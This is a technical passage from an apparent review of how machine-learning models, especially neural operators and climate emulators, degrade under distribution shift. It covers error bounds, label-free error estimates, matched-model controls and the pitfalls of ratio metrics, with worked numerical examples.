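Neural operators also differ in how they fail. In *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, Xie and Luo (2026) trained a Fourier neural operator and a DeepONet to predict a wave at a fixed later time, in a material where the wave's speed varies from place to place. The training inputs were sums of low-frequency sine waves. One shifted test added higher frequencies, and another changed how smoothly the wave speed varied.

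A Fourier neural operator splits its internal signals into waves and learns a separate multiplier for each of the lowest frequencies, called modes. The table shows its relative L2 error with different numbers of modes.

| Modes kept | In-distribution | Higher frequencies | Changed smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.207 | 1.298 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 1.356 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 0.239 | 1.467 | 0.060 |

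On higher frequencies, the error was six to seven times the in-distribution error and larger than the error from predicting zero everywhere. Keeping more modes didn't help. This makes sense if low-frequency training data barely constrain the multipliers for high frequencies, because extra modes then add more multipliers that the data don't determine. The errors also spread across the middle and high frequencies, not just the highest ones.

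DeepONet had a higher error in-distribution but degraded more gradually. Xie and Luo suggest that the gradual degradation may come from how DeepONet builds its answer. It adds up learned curves, with weights that depend on the input, so it has no separate multiplier for each frequency. DeepONets do still degrade, since the power laws that Zhu and colleagues measured on rougher inputs describe DeepONet errors.

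Xie and Luo used one random seed, so the rise from 1.298 to 1.467 could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the sixfold gap. A low error after a shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model is robust. In the last column, the error after the smoothness shift was less than a third of the in-distribution error, probably because that test was easier.

### What the general bounds guarantee

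Some theorems limit the growth of error for any architecture. The best known, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*, concerns classifiers that choose between two classes:

test error ≤ in-distribution error + ½d + λ.

The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the same family, between how often the two disagree on the training distribution and how often they disagree on the test distribution. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across both distributions that any one classifier in the family could achieve.

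Suppose a classifier has an in-distribution error of 5%, and two classifiers in its family disagree on 10% of training inputs and 70% of test inputs. Then ½d is at least 0.6, and the bound on test error is at least 65% even if λ is zero. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so the bound is not useful here.

Large neural networks will usually be in this position, because a flexible family contains classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. A less flexible family has a smaller d, but it may contain no classifier that works well on both distributions, which makes λ large. Testers can't calculate λ without the correct answers for the test data, so a small d alone doesn't guarantee low error on that data.

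For models that predict numbers, the usual bound relies on a Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function can have. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, then

change in average loss ≤ L × W₁,

where W₁, the 1-Wasserstein distance, uses the average distance that probability must move instead of the root mean square. In the squared-error version that Adcock and colleagues quote, the penalty added to the in-distribution error is W₂ times a constant, which depends on the slopes of the true rule and the model, and on the size of the inputs.

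The straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 can illustrate both bounds. If the test inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, every input moves by 1, so W₁ and W₂ are both 1. The gap between the line and the parabola has a steepest slope of 3 between 0 and 2. A tester who doesn't know the gap has to add the parabola's steepest slope, 4, to the line's slope, 1, which gives 5.

| Loss and distance | Slope used | Guaranteed maximum | Actual value |
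|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, W₁ | 3 | 3.06 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error, W₁ | 5 | 5.06 | 1.00 |
| Squared error, W₂ | 5 | 81.7 | 1.34 |

The squared-error bound is 61 times too high even in this easy case, with one input, a simple model and known slopes. For a deep network, a tester can get a value of L that is guaranteed to be large enough by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a difference. Ten layers that can each double a difference give 1,024, so the bound allows the output to change by about 10 when the inputs move by only 0.01. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the actual Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks without normalisation layers (which rescale signals between layers) can also be exponentially large. If the true rule has jumps, as at a shock wave in a gas, no finite L exists.

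These bounds are loose because they must hold even for the worst rule with the given slopes. They are still useful for very small shifts, where they rule out a sudden collapse in performance.

### When the true rule is very smooth

A stronger assumption about the true rule allows a much better guarantee. In September 2026, Adcock and colleagues proved such a guarantee for holomorphic functions, which remain differentiable when their inputs become complex numbers. Many equations with adjustable parameters have solutions that are holomorphic functions of those parameters. The exact values of a holomorphic function on any interval determine how it continues beyond that interval, which in principle removes the ambiguity described at the start of this section.

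In practice, small errors in the data bring it back. The sine wave and its polynomial are both holomorphic, and they differ by less than 0.007 on the training window.

With one input, this trade-off has a formula. Suppose the training inputs run from −1 to 1, the test inputs run from −ω to ω, and ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1). The function 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic except at x = −3, which gives it the limit ρ = ζ(3) = 5.83. Apart from constant factors, polynomials of degree n can approximate it with an error of n(ζ(ω)/ρ)ⁿ. For any ω below 3, this error shrinks as n grows, so in principle the function can be extended almost to −3.

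But errors in the fit can grow by a factor of up to nζ(ω)ⁿ outside the training range. For ω = 1.5 and n = 10, the approximation error is about 0.003 and the amplification factor is about 150,000. An error of 0.000001 on the training range could then become 0.15. A lower degree would amplify errors less but approximate the function less well.

The main theorem concerns functions of many inputs, even infinitely many, that are smoother in the later inputs than in the early ones. Most inputs then need only simple polynomials, which keeps the amplification factor below √k for a polynomial with k terms. With m training examples, the worst error over the whole test region is at most proportional to

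(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

plus a term for errors in the data. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller for rules that get smoother faster. If p = ½, ten times as much data cuts the error roughly tenfold, apart from the logarithm. If the test region extends every input's range by the same limited factor, the error falls at the same rate as the in-distribution error. It also doesn't matter how the test inputs are spread within the region, so the Wasserstein distance plays no part.

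The main condition on the region is Σ bᵢ(ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p−1) − 1) < ε, where ωᵢ is how far the test region extends in input i, bᵢ is larger if the rule is less smooth in that input, and ε is a fixed limit. The test region can therefore extend far in inputs where the rule is smooth, but only a little in inputs where it is rough. A similar theorem for neural operators allows test functions to be rougher than the training functions if the operator is smooth enough.

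The theorem assumes that the training inputs are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, that the network is specially designed for the test region, and that training finds the best possible fit. Ordinary networks did well in the experiments anyway. On a standard formula for an electrical circuit, ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 2.5 in distribution and about 1.5 when every range was 30% wider. In a polynomial test with 32 inputs, the theory guaranteed no improvement beyond ω = 1.34, but the error still fell at ω = 1.8.

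This is good evidence that some physical models extrapolate well because of smoothness rather than closeness to the training data. But it can't be used to predict a particular degradation curve, because the constant in front of the rate is unknown. Adcock and colleagues also acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption that some problems don't satisfy, and they exclude forecasts beyond the training horizon.

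### Estimating error without the correct answers

A tester without the correct outputs for the shifted data can still look for signs of error in the model's predictions. For classifiers, the simplest sign is a fall in confidence, the probability the model assigns to its chosen class. A perfectly calibrated classifier with an average confidence of 70% is right 70% of the time. Real classifiers are often overconfident, so Guillory and colleagues estimate the drop in accuracy from the difference in average confidence between the ordinary and shifted data.

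Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 76% on ordinary data and its average confidence is 82%. On new photographs, its average confidence falls to 65%. One estimate of its accuracy on the new photographs is simply that 65%. Another subtracts the 17-point fall in confidence from the original 76% accuracy, which gives 59%. This corrects for the classifier's overconfidence if it is the same size on both sets. Guillory and colleagues fit a straight line relating falls in accuracy to falls in confidence on corrupted images, which allows a one-point fall in confidence to predict a larger or smaller fall in accuracy.

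The constant that Kang and colleagues found may explain why this often works. If ten classes are equally common in training, a network that moves towards the class frequencies also moves towards a confidence of 10%. But suppose 95% of a hospital's training scans come from healthy patients. On unfamiliar scans, the network would move towards 95% confidence that the patient is healthy, even if half the new patients are ill and its accuracy is 50%. The method also fails when a model is confidently wrong, which adversarial inputs are designed to cause. It doesn't apply to ordinary neural operators, because they don't output probabilities.

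Comparing several models avoids the need for probabilities. When two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of the test inputs, the average error is at least 15%. There is no matching upper limit, because they can agree on a wrong answer. (Turning agreement into an accuracy estimate takes a further assumption, such as a linear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.)

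Models of the same design are especially likely to make similar errors. If many people each fitted a straight line to their own 1,000 random points on the parabola between 0 and 1, their predictions at x = 3 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, but every prediction would be wrong by about 6.17. Disagreement among models of one design measures how much the training data leave their predictions undetermined, but not whether the design suits the true rule.

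For the neural operator that Dong and Cheng studied, a tester can calculate the error more directly, because the correct multiplier for each wave is known to be 1/λ. Suppose the model uses 0.24 instead of 0.25 for a wave with λ = 4, and 0.03 instead of 0.01 for a finer wave with λ = 100. By their formula, the error per unit of wave strength is √4 × 0.01 = 0.02 for the first wave and √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 for the second. Moving all the strength from the first wave to the second would raise the error tenfold.

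When every test wave lies within the training frequencies, this estimate is the exact formula for the error, so it is unsurprising that their correlation was 1.000. When Dong and Cheng added higher frequencies, estimates based only on the training frequencies had a correlation of 0.31 with the error, compared with 0.94 for the total strength of the added waves. The larger limitation is that the estimate requires 1/λ for every wave, which is enough to calculate the correct solution directly, so the method is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them in practice.

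Another check for models that forecast over time is that predicting an hour ahead in one step should give the same result as predicting half an hour ahead twice. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained networks that accept different step lengths and used the difference between the two forecasts as a warning signal. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and the true dynamics over a half-step multiply the difference between two starting states by at most L, the two forecasts can differ by at most ε(2 + L).

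A large difference between the two forecasts therefore proves that something is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that the model is accurate. For a model that always returns its input unchanged, the difference is zero. Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to make the two forecasts match, and the networks learned to copy their input. The check therefore works only for models trained on correct answers at several step lengths.

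The signal was tested on a chemical reaction, a gas with shock waves, and a ball bouncing in a box. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the signal ranks a case from the worst quarter above one from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives scores for forecasts of 32 time steps, both from the main run and averaged over three retrained networks.

| System | Ordinary test, main run | Ordinary test, three networks | Far shift, main run | Far shift, three networks |
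|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gas | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The signal usually helps, but its almost perfect scores for the gas did not hold after retraining. It did worse than chance for the ball under unfamiliar gravity and bounciness. Lakshmanan and Chopra explain that the errors there come from miscounting collisions, which the long and short steps can get wrong in the same way. On the ordinary tests, the signal averaged 0.82 in the main run, compared with 0.77 for disagreement among three separately trained networks, but the gas scores changed so much with retraining that this lead is not reliable.

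The scores also measure only how well the signal ranks cases within one test set. They show whether it identifies the worst quarter of the shifted cases, but not whether it detects that the average error has doubled since the last test. Ranking is enough for deciding which cases to give to the solver. At 64 steps on the ordinary tests, giving the solver the quarter of cases with the strongest warnings cut the average error by 43% to 52%, while giving it a random quarter would cut the error by 25%.

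To draw a degradation curve, a tester with a solver would do better to calculate some correct answers at each shift size. If the standard deviation of the errors is half their average, 25 solver runs estimate that average with a standard error of 10% of its value. The same runs can show whether a label-free signal works on that kind of shift before the tester relies on it for thousands of other cases.

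## Is the model worse, or is the shifted test harder?

A model's error on shifted data can be high because the model is outside the conditions it learned from, or because the new cases may be hard for any model. The error alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. Summer rain, for example, often falls in short local storms, which can be harder to predict than broad winter fronts even for a model trained only on summers.

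To separate these two causes, a tester can train a second model of the same design on the shifted distribution. This is called a matched model, and its error shows how hard the shifted distribution is for that design. The controlled degradation ratio is then

original model's error on the shifted data ÷ matched model's error on the same data.

Suppose a rainfall model trained on winter days has an error of 0.20 on new winter days and 0.30 on summer days. The raw degradation ratio, which divides the summer error by the model's own in-distribution error, is 1.50. But a model of the same design trained on summer days has an error of 0.27 in summer. The controlled ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.27, or 1.11, so training on winter days instead of summer days made the summer error only 11% higher.

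The raw ratio is the product of a factor for difficulty and the controlled ratio:

0.30/0.20 = (0.27/0.20) × (0.30/0.27), or 1.50 = 1.35 × 1.11.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.405 = 0.300 + 0.105. On the log scale, difficulty accounts for 74% of the rise. By subtraction, it accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10, or 70%.

The control doesn't always shrink the effect. The straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 has a root-mean-square error of 1.16 between 1 and 2, 15.5 times its in-distribution error. A line fitted between 1 and 2 has an error of 0.075 there, exactly the same as the first line's error on its own interval, so none of the rise comes from difficulty. Shikhman's test of boundary values already includes matched models because each family of boundaries had its own model. The model trained on the original boundaries and tested on the shifted ones has a raw ratio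 of 6.3 and a controlled ratio of 4.8. In the reverse direction, the raw ratio is 5.9 and the controlled ratio is 7.7. The control raises the ratio in this case because the original boundaries are an easier test. The matched models' errors were 0.078 on the original boundaries and 0.102 on the shifted ones.

*Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) includes an early version of this control. The researchers trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews across 22 types of product. Some types were much harder than others, which made an average of differences uninformative, so they used a ratio. They divided each method's error on the target product by the error of the same simple linear classifier, trained on that product. A generally better method therefore got a lower ratio even if it lost just as much from the shift.

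### Harder domains in language and image tests

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use subtraction instead. When a model is tested on a new domain, the source drop is how far its score falls below its score on its own domain, and the target drop is how far it falls below the matched model's score on the new domain. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-domain scores (source minus target). In their example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others.

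| Test domain | Original model | Matched model | Source drop | Target drop | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The source drop is the same in both rows, but on domain C the original model beats a model trained for that domain.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models on seven language tasks. On question answering, the worst source drop for one large model, RoBERTa-L, was 6.0 points, but its worst target drop was only 2.5. Shifts to harder topics therefore made the model look more fragile than it was. On a task that requires finding opinions about particular features of a product, the same model's worst source drop was 35 points and its worst target drop was 32, a failure too large for difficulty to explain.

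For models fine-tuned on one domain, the difference in difficulty explained 75% to 96% of the variation in source drops on five of the seven tasks. It explained much less on the other two (27% and 34%), which also had the largest average drops. This pattern arises because a model's score on a new domain usually followed the matched model's score there much more closely than its own score on its training domain. In most of these tests, the score depended more on the test domain than on the training domain.

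Removing the effect of test difficulty can also make a degradation curve clearer. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between domains by how much their word frequencies differed. For ordinary sentiment classification, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the source drop and 0.73 with the target drop. For question answering, both correlations were close to zero, but there was almost no average drop to predict.

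A full matched model needs as many labelled examples from the new domain as the original model had from the old one. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that includes the wildlife-camera test described earlier, found this impractical for all its datasets. For four of them, it instead trained a model on a mixture of both domains and tested it on the new one. On wheat fields in countries missing from the original model's training data, the mixed model scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the original. Wheat is harder to detect where it grows densely, but the mixed model's score shows that density can't explain the original model's whole drop in performance. A full matched model might score even higher, because it wouldn't have to fit both domains.

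The same approach can also show that a shift mostly makes the test harder. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) trained networks to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, using different mixtures of original and shifted data. Adding shifted data helped substantially on four natural shifts but made almost no difference on a test set of images selected for difficulty, so those images were probably hard rather than unfamiliar.

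### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Nobody can train a matched model on the climate of 2080. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using seasons as a substitute. Training a model on winters and testing it on summers gives a large, realistic shift, and the data already include the summers needed to train a matched model. Similarly, climate scientists judge estimates of long-term warming partly by how well a climate model reproduces the seasonal cycle.

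They first checked that the climate has shifted measurably. Using ERA5, they compared monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, moisture and air-pressure patterns in 1979–1988 with those in later periods. With all three distance measures they tried, the evidence for a difference was stronger for later periods.

More importantly, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked whether models that handle a change of season well also handle climate change well. They generated 200 small network designs with random settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Each network predicted monthly rainfall at a location from temperature, moisture and the height of a pressure level. In each of four regions, they trained every design once on the cooler season to test it on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 to test it on 2019–2025. They left out designs that fitted their training data poorly.

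In three of the four regions, the designs with lower errors on the unfamiliar season also tended to have lower errors in the later period, and the relationship was statistically significant. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues attribute the exception to a climate shift too weak to separate the designs. They suggest spotting such cases in advance by comparing errors before and after the shift, but that requires data from the later period, which a real forecast would not have.

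This check supports using seasons to rank similar networks, but it doesn't show that the size of the seasonal loss predicts the size of the loss from climate change. The check also compared raw errors rather than controlled ratios, so a network that was better at predicting rain would have done well on both tests without being more robust. Three monthly averages also leave out much of what determines rainfall. The same three values could go with different amounts of rain in winter and summer, in which case the seasonal test isn't a pure covariate shift.

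### The ClimSim experiment

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied the matched-model control to ClimSim, a dataset from a ten-year climate simulation that combines a coarse global model with a detailed model of clouds. Networks trained on ClimSim are meant to replace the detailed model. They take the state of a column of air and predict how clouds and other small-scale processes will change it.

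The experiment used seven designs, including the five best entries in a public competition. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained each design three times for every combination of four regions and four seasons, which produced 336 models. They tested each model on the other three seasons in its region, for a total of 1,008 shifted tests. The control needed no extra training, because the models trained on summer, for example, were also the matched models for every test on summer data.

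They measured the shift between seasons by energy distance and correlated it with the logarithm of the controlled ratio.

| Grouped by | Group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Northern mid-latitudes | 0.57 |
| | Northern tropics | 0.45 |
| | Southern tropics | 0.47 |
| | Southern mid-latitudes | 0.54 |
| Process | Heat, moisture and cloud | 0.32 |
| | Radiation | 0.51 |
| | Rain, snow and wind | 0.54 |
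| Training season | December–February | 0.48 |
| | June–August | 0.35 |
| | March–May | 0.27 |
| | September–November | 0.21 |

All the correlations are positive, and so are those for the seven designs, which range from 0.34 to 0.54. So the models tended to lose more accuracy on more distant seasons, even after allowing for difficulty. But distance explains only about a third of the variation where the correlation is 0.57, and about 4% where it is 0.21. It would not usefully predict the loss of accuracy for a single model and season.

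The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results. Energy distance is the same in both directions, so the four seasons give only six distances, which are shared by the 252 results behind most of the regional correlations. The southern mid-latitude correlation uses 150 results, because most of the results for three designs are missing there.

Some radiation results also broke the trend. Models trained on December–February or June–August did better on March–May than on September–November, although March–May was farther from the training data by energy distance. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain that the distance covers the whole state of the atmosphere, while each kind of radiation depends on a few variables. Incoming sunlight in March–May, for instance, is closer to that of June–August.

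A few controlled ratios were below 1, mainly for changes in cloud water and ice. In these cases, models trained on September–November predicted June–August better than models trained on June–August. The June–August values lay mostly within the September–November range and included fewer extremes, so September–November supplied better training data.

### A robust model can still be the worse choice

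To find out what makes a model robust, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared four models that predict the sunlight absorbed at the ground and the heat radiation arriving from the air above. One was a physical model, whose formulas for sunlight and heat had 38 adjustable parameters. Two were standard neural networks with about 8 million parameters each. The fourth was a compositional network, which used separate smaller networks for sunlight under clear skies, sunlight under cloudy skies, heat under clear skies and heat under cloudy skies. Each smaller network received only the inputs relevant to its part, and the physical model determined how to blend the clear-sky and cloudy-sky predictions.

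In the northern mid-latitudes, the physical model degraded least whichever season it was trained on, but it was the least accurate in-distribution. The compositional network fell between the physical model and the standard networks on both measures. This suggests that dividing the problem along physical lines helps, but the compositional network had about a quarter as many parameters as the standard ones, so the division may not account for all of the improvement.

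A user who relied on the ratios alone would have chosen the wrong model. One of the standard networks degraded more steeply than the more robust models but was still more accurate on every season tested. Suppose a physical model has an error of 0.50 on a new season and its matched model has 0.48, while a neural network has 0.30 and its matched model has 0.20. The controlled ratios are 1.04 and 1.50, but the neural network has the lower error. A model too simple to fit any season well can have a ratio near 1 because its matched model is just as limited. The neural network's steeper degradation would matter more for a larger shift, where its error might exceed the physical model's.

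### Where the control misleads

The most obvious weakness of a matched model is that it needs labelled data from the shifted distribution. A climate simulation can supply data for a future climate, but the matched model then measures how hard the simulated future is to predict, not the real one. If only a few labels are available, a tester might retrain only part of the model. *BREEDS* (2020) tried this with image classifiers tested on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. Retraining the last layer on the new data reduced the drop, but accuracy stayed well below that of networks trained entirely on the new data. Using the partly retrained network as the matched model would therefore make the test look harder than it is.

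The two training sets should also be the same size. If the summer model in the first example had seen only a tenth as many days as the winter model, its error might be 0.36 instead of 0.27. The controlled ratio would fall to 0.83, and the winter model would appear to benefit from the shift.

Even with equal sizes, one training set may be more informative than the other. Suppose the true rule is a straight line, the measurements are noisy, and the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A matched model fits a line to n training points spread the same way, and its average squared distance from the true line is about 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. If half the training points are at −1 and half at 1 instead, the figure is 1.33σ²/n. The mismatched training set gives a squared error one-third lower, because points far apart determine the slope better. (If the true rule were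 curved, the same training set would miss the curve completely.)

More complicated models can behave the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) finds that a mismatch between the training and test distributions can reduce error in a method that predicts from similarities to training examples. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that pretraining on the test distribution of tasks isn't always best for simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in their input.

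A better training method for the matched model would not always solve this problem. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that mismatched training data can be better even with the best efficient learning method for each training set. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

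The construction uses functions that look random without a secret n-bit key. Each input is a string of n bits, and on n special inputs the function returns the bits of the key. If the test inputs are drawn evenly from all 2ⁿ strings, a training example from the same distribution is special with probability n/2ⁿ, about 10⁻²⁸ for n = 100. A matched model's training data would almost certainly include no special inputs, so the model could do little better than guess. A model trained only on the special inputs would learn the key and could then compute every answer.

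The controlled ratio in this example would be close to zero, although almost every test input lies outside the training support. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The example also depends on the learner having limited computing power, since with unlimited time it could work out the function from ordinary training examples.

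A controlled ratio therefore compares two training sets on one test. If the shift raises the error by 10% but a more informative original training set lowers it by 15%, the ratio is 1.10 × 0.85, or about 0.94, which hides the degradation. A tester can reduce this problem by also training a model on a mixture of the two distributions and measuring difficulty as the lowest error any of the models achieves on the shifted data.

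### Other ways to measure difficulty

A physics-based model can indicate how hard a test is without depending on a training set, as HRES did for record-breaking weather. But what is hard for a physics-based solver may not be hard for a neural network. In a purely simulated test, the solver also generates the correct answers, so its error is zero. To measure difficulty, the tester would have to use a second solver, or the same one on a coarser grid.

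Unlike a matched model trained on observations, a physics-based model can also estimate difficulty in a climate that hasn't occurred yet. In *How Global Warming Changes the Difficulty of Synoptic Weather Forecasting*, Scher and Messori (2020) combined a climate model with an ensemble weather model. In a scenario with continued high emissions, large-scale weather patterns could become easier to predict, especially in the Northern Hemisphere, because the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles weakens. Weekly rainfall totals in summer could become harder to predict in most regions. These results suggest that whether prediction gets easier or harder depends on the variable, whereas Stanley-Clamp and colleagues expect a warmer climate to be harder to predict because extremes become more common. If so, a raw ratio could overstate degradation for rainfall and understate it for large-scale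 patterns.

For images and text, human accuracy can serve as the reference. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible, and classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The paper also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set. To check whether the new version was harder, it gave people the images from both versions that classifiers got wrong most often. Four people did better on the original set and five on the new one. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, five trained people were equally accurate on the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests, while every model did worse on the rebuilt one. On object classes, the people's lead over the best model grew from 4 points to 10.

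This is good evidence that the new images were not harder for people, but they could still be harder for neural networks in ways that people don't notice. Training a network on images selected in the new way would test this directly. Human performance also can't show whether a shifted test is harder for most physical simulations, because nobody can look at a column of air and estimate how clouds will change its temperature.

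Another reference is irreducible noise, the part of the error that no model could remove using the same inputs. For weather, Scher and Messori use the spread of their ensemble's forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. If the errors in the winter–summer example are root-mean-square errors, and the noise is 0.12 in winter and 0.24 in summer, the noise can be subtracted in squares:

| Season | Total error | Noise | Remaining error |
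|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.20 | 0.12 | √(0.0400 − 0.0144) = 0.16 |
| Summer | 0.30 | 0.24 | √(0.0900 − 0.0576) = 0.18 |

The part of the error that a better model could remove rises by only 12.5%. But noise is just one source of difficulty. Even a simulation with no noise can be harder to predict in summer if the rule connecting inputs to outputs is more complicated then. A matched model's error would include that difficulty, which a noise estimate would miss.

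*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts. The first comes from hard cases that were already common in training becoming more frequent, the second from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, and the third from cases that were rare or absent in training. A tester can estimate the first part without labels from the new distribution.

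Under a pure covariate shift, reweighting estimates how much of the rise in error comes from a changed mix of familiar cases. Suppose the winter model's error is 0.40 on stormy days and 0.15 on calm ones, and 20% of winter days are stormy, so its average error is 0.20. If half of summer days are stormy, the same errors would average 0.275. More frequent storms would then explain 0.075 of the rise to 0.30. To calculate this, the tester needs only the weather records from summer, not the correct answers. The estimate assumes that summer storms resemble winter ones, and it can't cover days hotter than any in the winter data.

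## How can the degradation curves of different models be compared?

Which of two models degrades less can depend on how the drop in performance is measured. Suppose model A's error rises from 0.02 in-distribution to 0.10 on a shifted test, and model B's rises from 0.08 to 0.16. Both errors increase by 0.08, so the models degrade equally in absolute terms, but A degrades more in relative terms because its error grows fivefold while B's doubles.

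| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the shifted test | 0.10 | 0.16 | A |
| Increase in error | 0.08 | 0.08 | equal |
| Shifted error ÷ in-distribution error | 5 | 2 | B |

A is the better model to use at both of these distances. The ratio is mainly useful for predicting error farther out, and only if errors grow by multiplication. If another step of the same size multiplied each model's error by the same factor as before, A would reach 0.50 and B only 0.32. If it instead added another 0.08 to each, A would still have the lower error, at 0.18 against 0.24. Two points per model aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

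For classifiers, even the ratio can rank models differently depending on whether it is calculated from errors or accuracies. If the errors above are error rates, A's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% and B's from 92% to 84%. A keeps 91.8% of its accuracy and B keeps 91.3%, so A now ranks slightly ahead. A paper that reports a ratio should state which kind it uses.

### Better training data, worse ratios

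The same conflict appears in real results from PhysBiasBench, the benchmark that varies a simulation's time step and the complexity of its initial condition. Chu and colleagues trained the models on three equal-sized mixtures of data from the same three cells. One mixture gave extra weight to the simplest cell, one weighted the cells equally, and one gave extra weight to the most complex cell. The table shows the average relative L2 error and the average ShiftDamage, which is a model's error in a cell divided by its error on the trained cells.

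| What is unfamiliar | Error: simple | Error: balanced | Error: complex | ShiftDamage: simple | ShiftDamage: balanced | ShiftDamage: complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained cells) | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Combination | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 2.77 |
| Time step | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.98 |
| Initial condition | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
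| Both | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.96 |

Switching from the simple mixture to the complex one lowered the error in every row but raised ShiftDamage in every shifted row. ShiftDamage rose because the error on the trained cells, its denominator, fell by a larger percentage than the error on the shifted cells. For unfamiliar time steps, the error fell by 2.8%, compared with 6.7% on the trained cells. The difference between those two errors barely changed, from 0.196 to 0.200. The complex mixture was therefore better as measured by error, about the same by the difference, and worse by ShiftDamage. It is the better choice of training data because its models were more accurate on average in every group.

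The balanced and complex mixtures perform more similarly. Their average errors differ by at most 0.004, and the complex mixture is very slightly worse in two rows. Despite these similar averages, the complex mixture's error was 9.5% lower than the balanced mixture's in the trained cell with the longest time steps and 7.6% higher in the trained cell with the shortest.

Larger models had worse ratios too. When the time step was unfamiliar, with or without an unfamiliar initial condition, mean ShiftDamage was 4.22 for the small pretrained models and 6.28 for the large ones. But the large version had the lowest error over the whole grid in 23 of 40 design–equation pairs. Among the five designs, DPOT had the highest average ShiftDamage, 8.66, but also the lowest average error on the first predicted frame of the trained cells. A ratio can therefore make a model look fragile because its error on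 familiar data is low.

### How averaging changes the ratio

For unfamiliar time steps under the balanced mixture, the ratio of the average errors is 0.428 ÷ 0.225, or 1.9. The median ShiftDamage is also 1.9, but the mean is 4.75. Three invented equations illustrate why the mean is higher.

| Equation | Error on trained cells | Error on shifted cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12.0 |
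| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.8 |

The mean ratio of shifted error to trained error is 5.2, although two of the three errors did not double. Dividing the average shifted error by the average trained error gives 1.97. This ratio of averages equals Σ bᵢrᵢ ÷ Σ bᵢ, where bᵢ is an equation's baseline error and rᵢ is its ratio, so each ratio is weighted by the equation's baseline error. Equation 1 has a weight of 1.5% in the ratio of averages and 33% in the mean ratio.

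In PhysBiasBench, Fisher–KPP has a tiny baseline error, like equation 1. On the wave equation, ShiftDamage averaged around 9, and the models' baseline errors ranged from about 3% to 133%. A model with a 133% baseline error could hardly get nine times worse, so the models with small baseline errors probably account for most of that average.

Unseen combinations of familiar settings also look less alarming when the errors are averaged first, since the average error rose by only a quarter.

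None of these averages is wrong. The ratio of averages is the right choice for someone who cares about the size of the errors, while the median or the geometric mean (3.4 for the invented equations) suits someone who wants every equation to count equally. The mean ratio is the hardest to defend, since a single near-zero baseline error can largely determine it. Publishing the raw errors next to any ratio lets readers calculate whichever average they need.

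### Scaling by a reference model

Image researchers met these problems earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they divided each network's error by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For one corruption, the score is

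CE = (sum of the network's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates).

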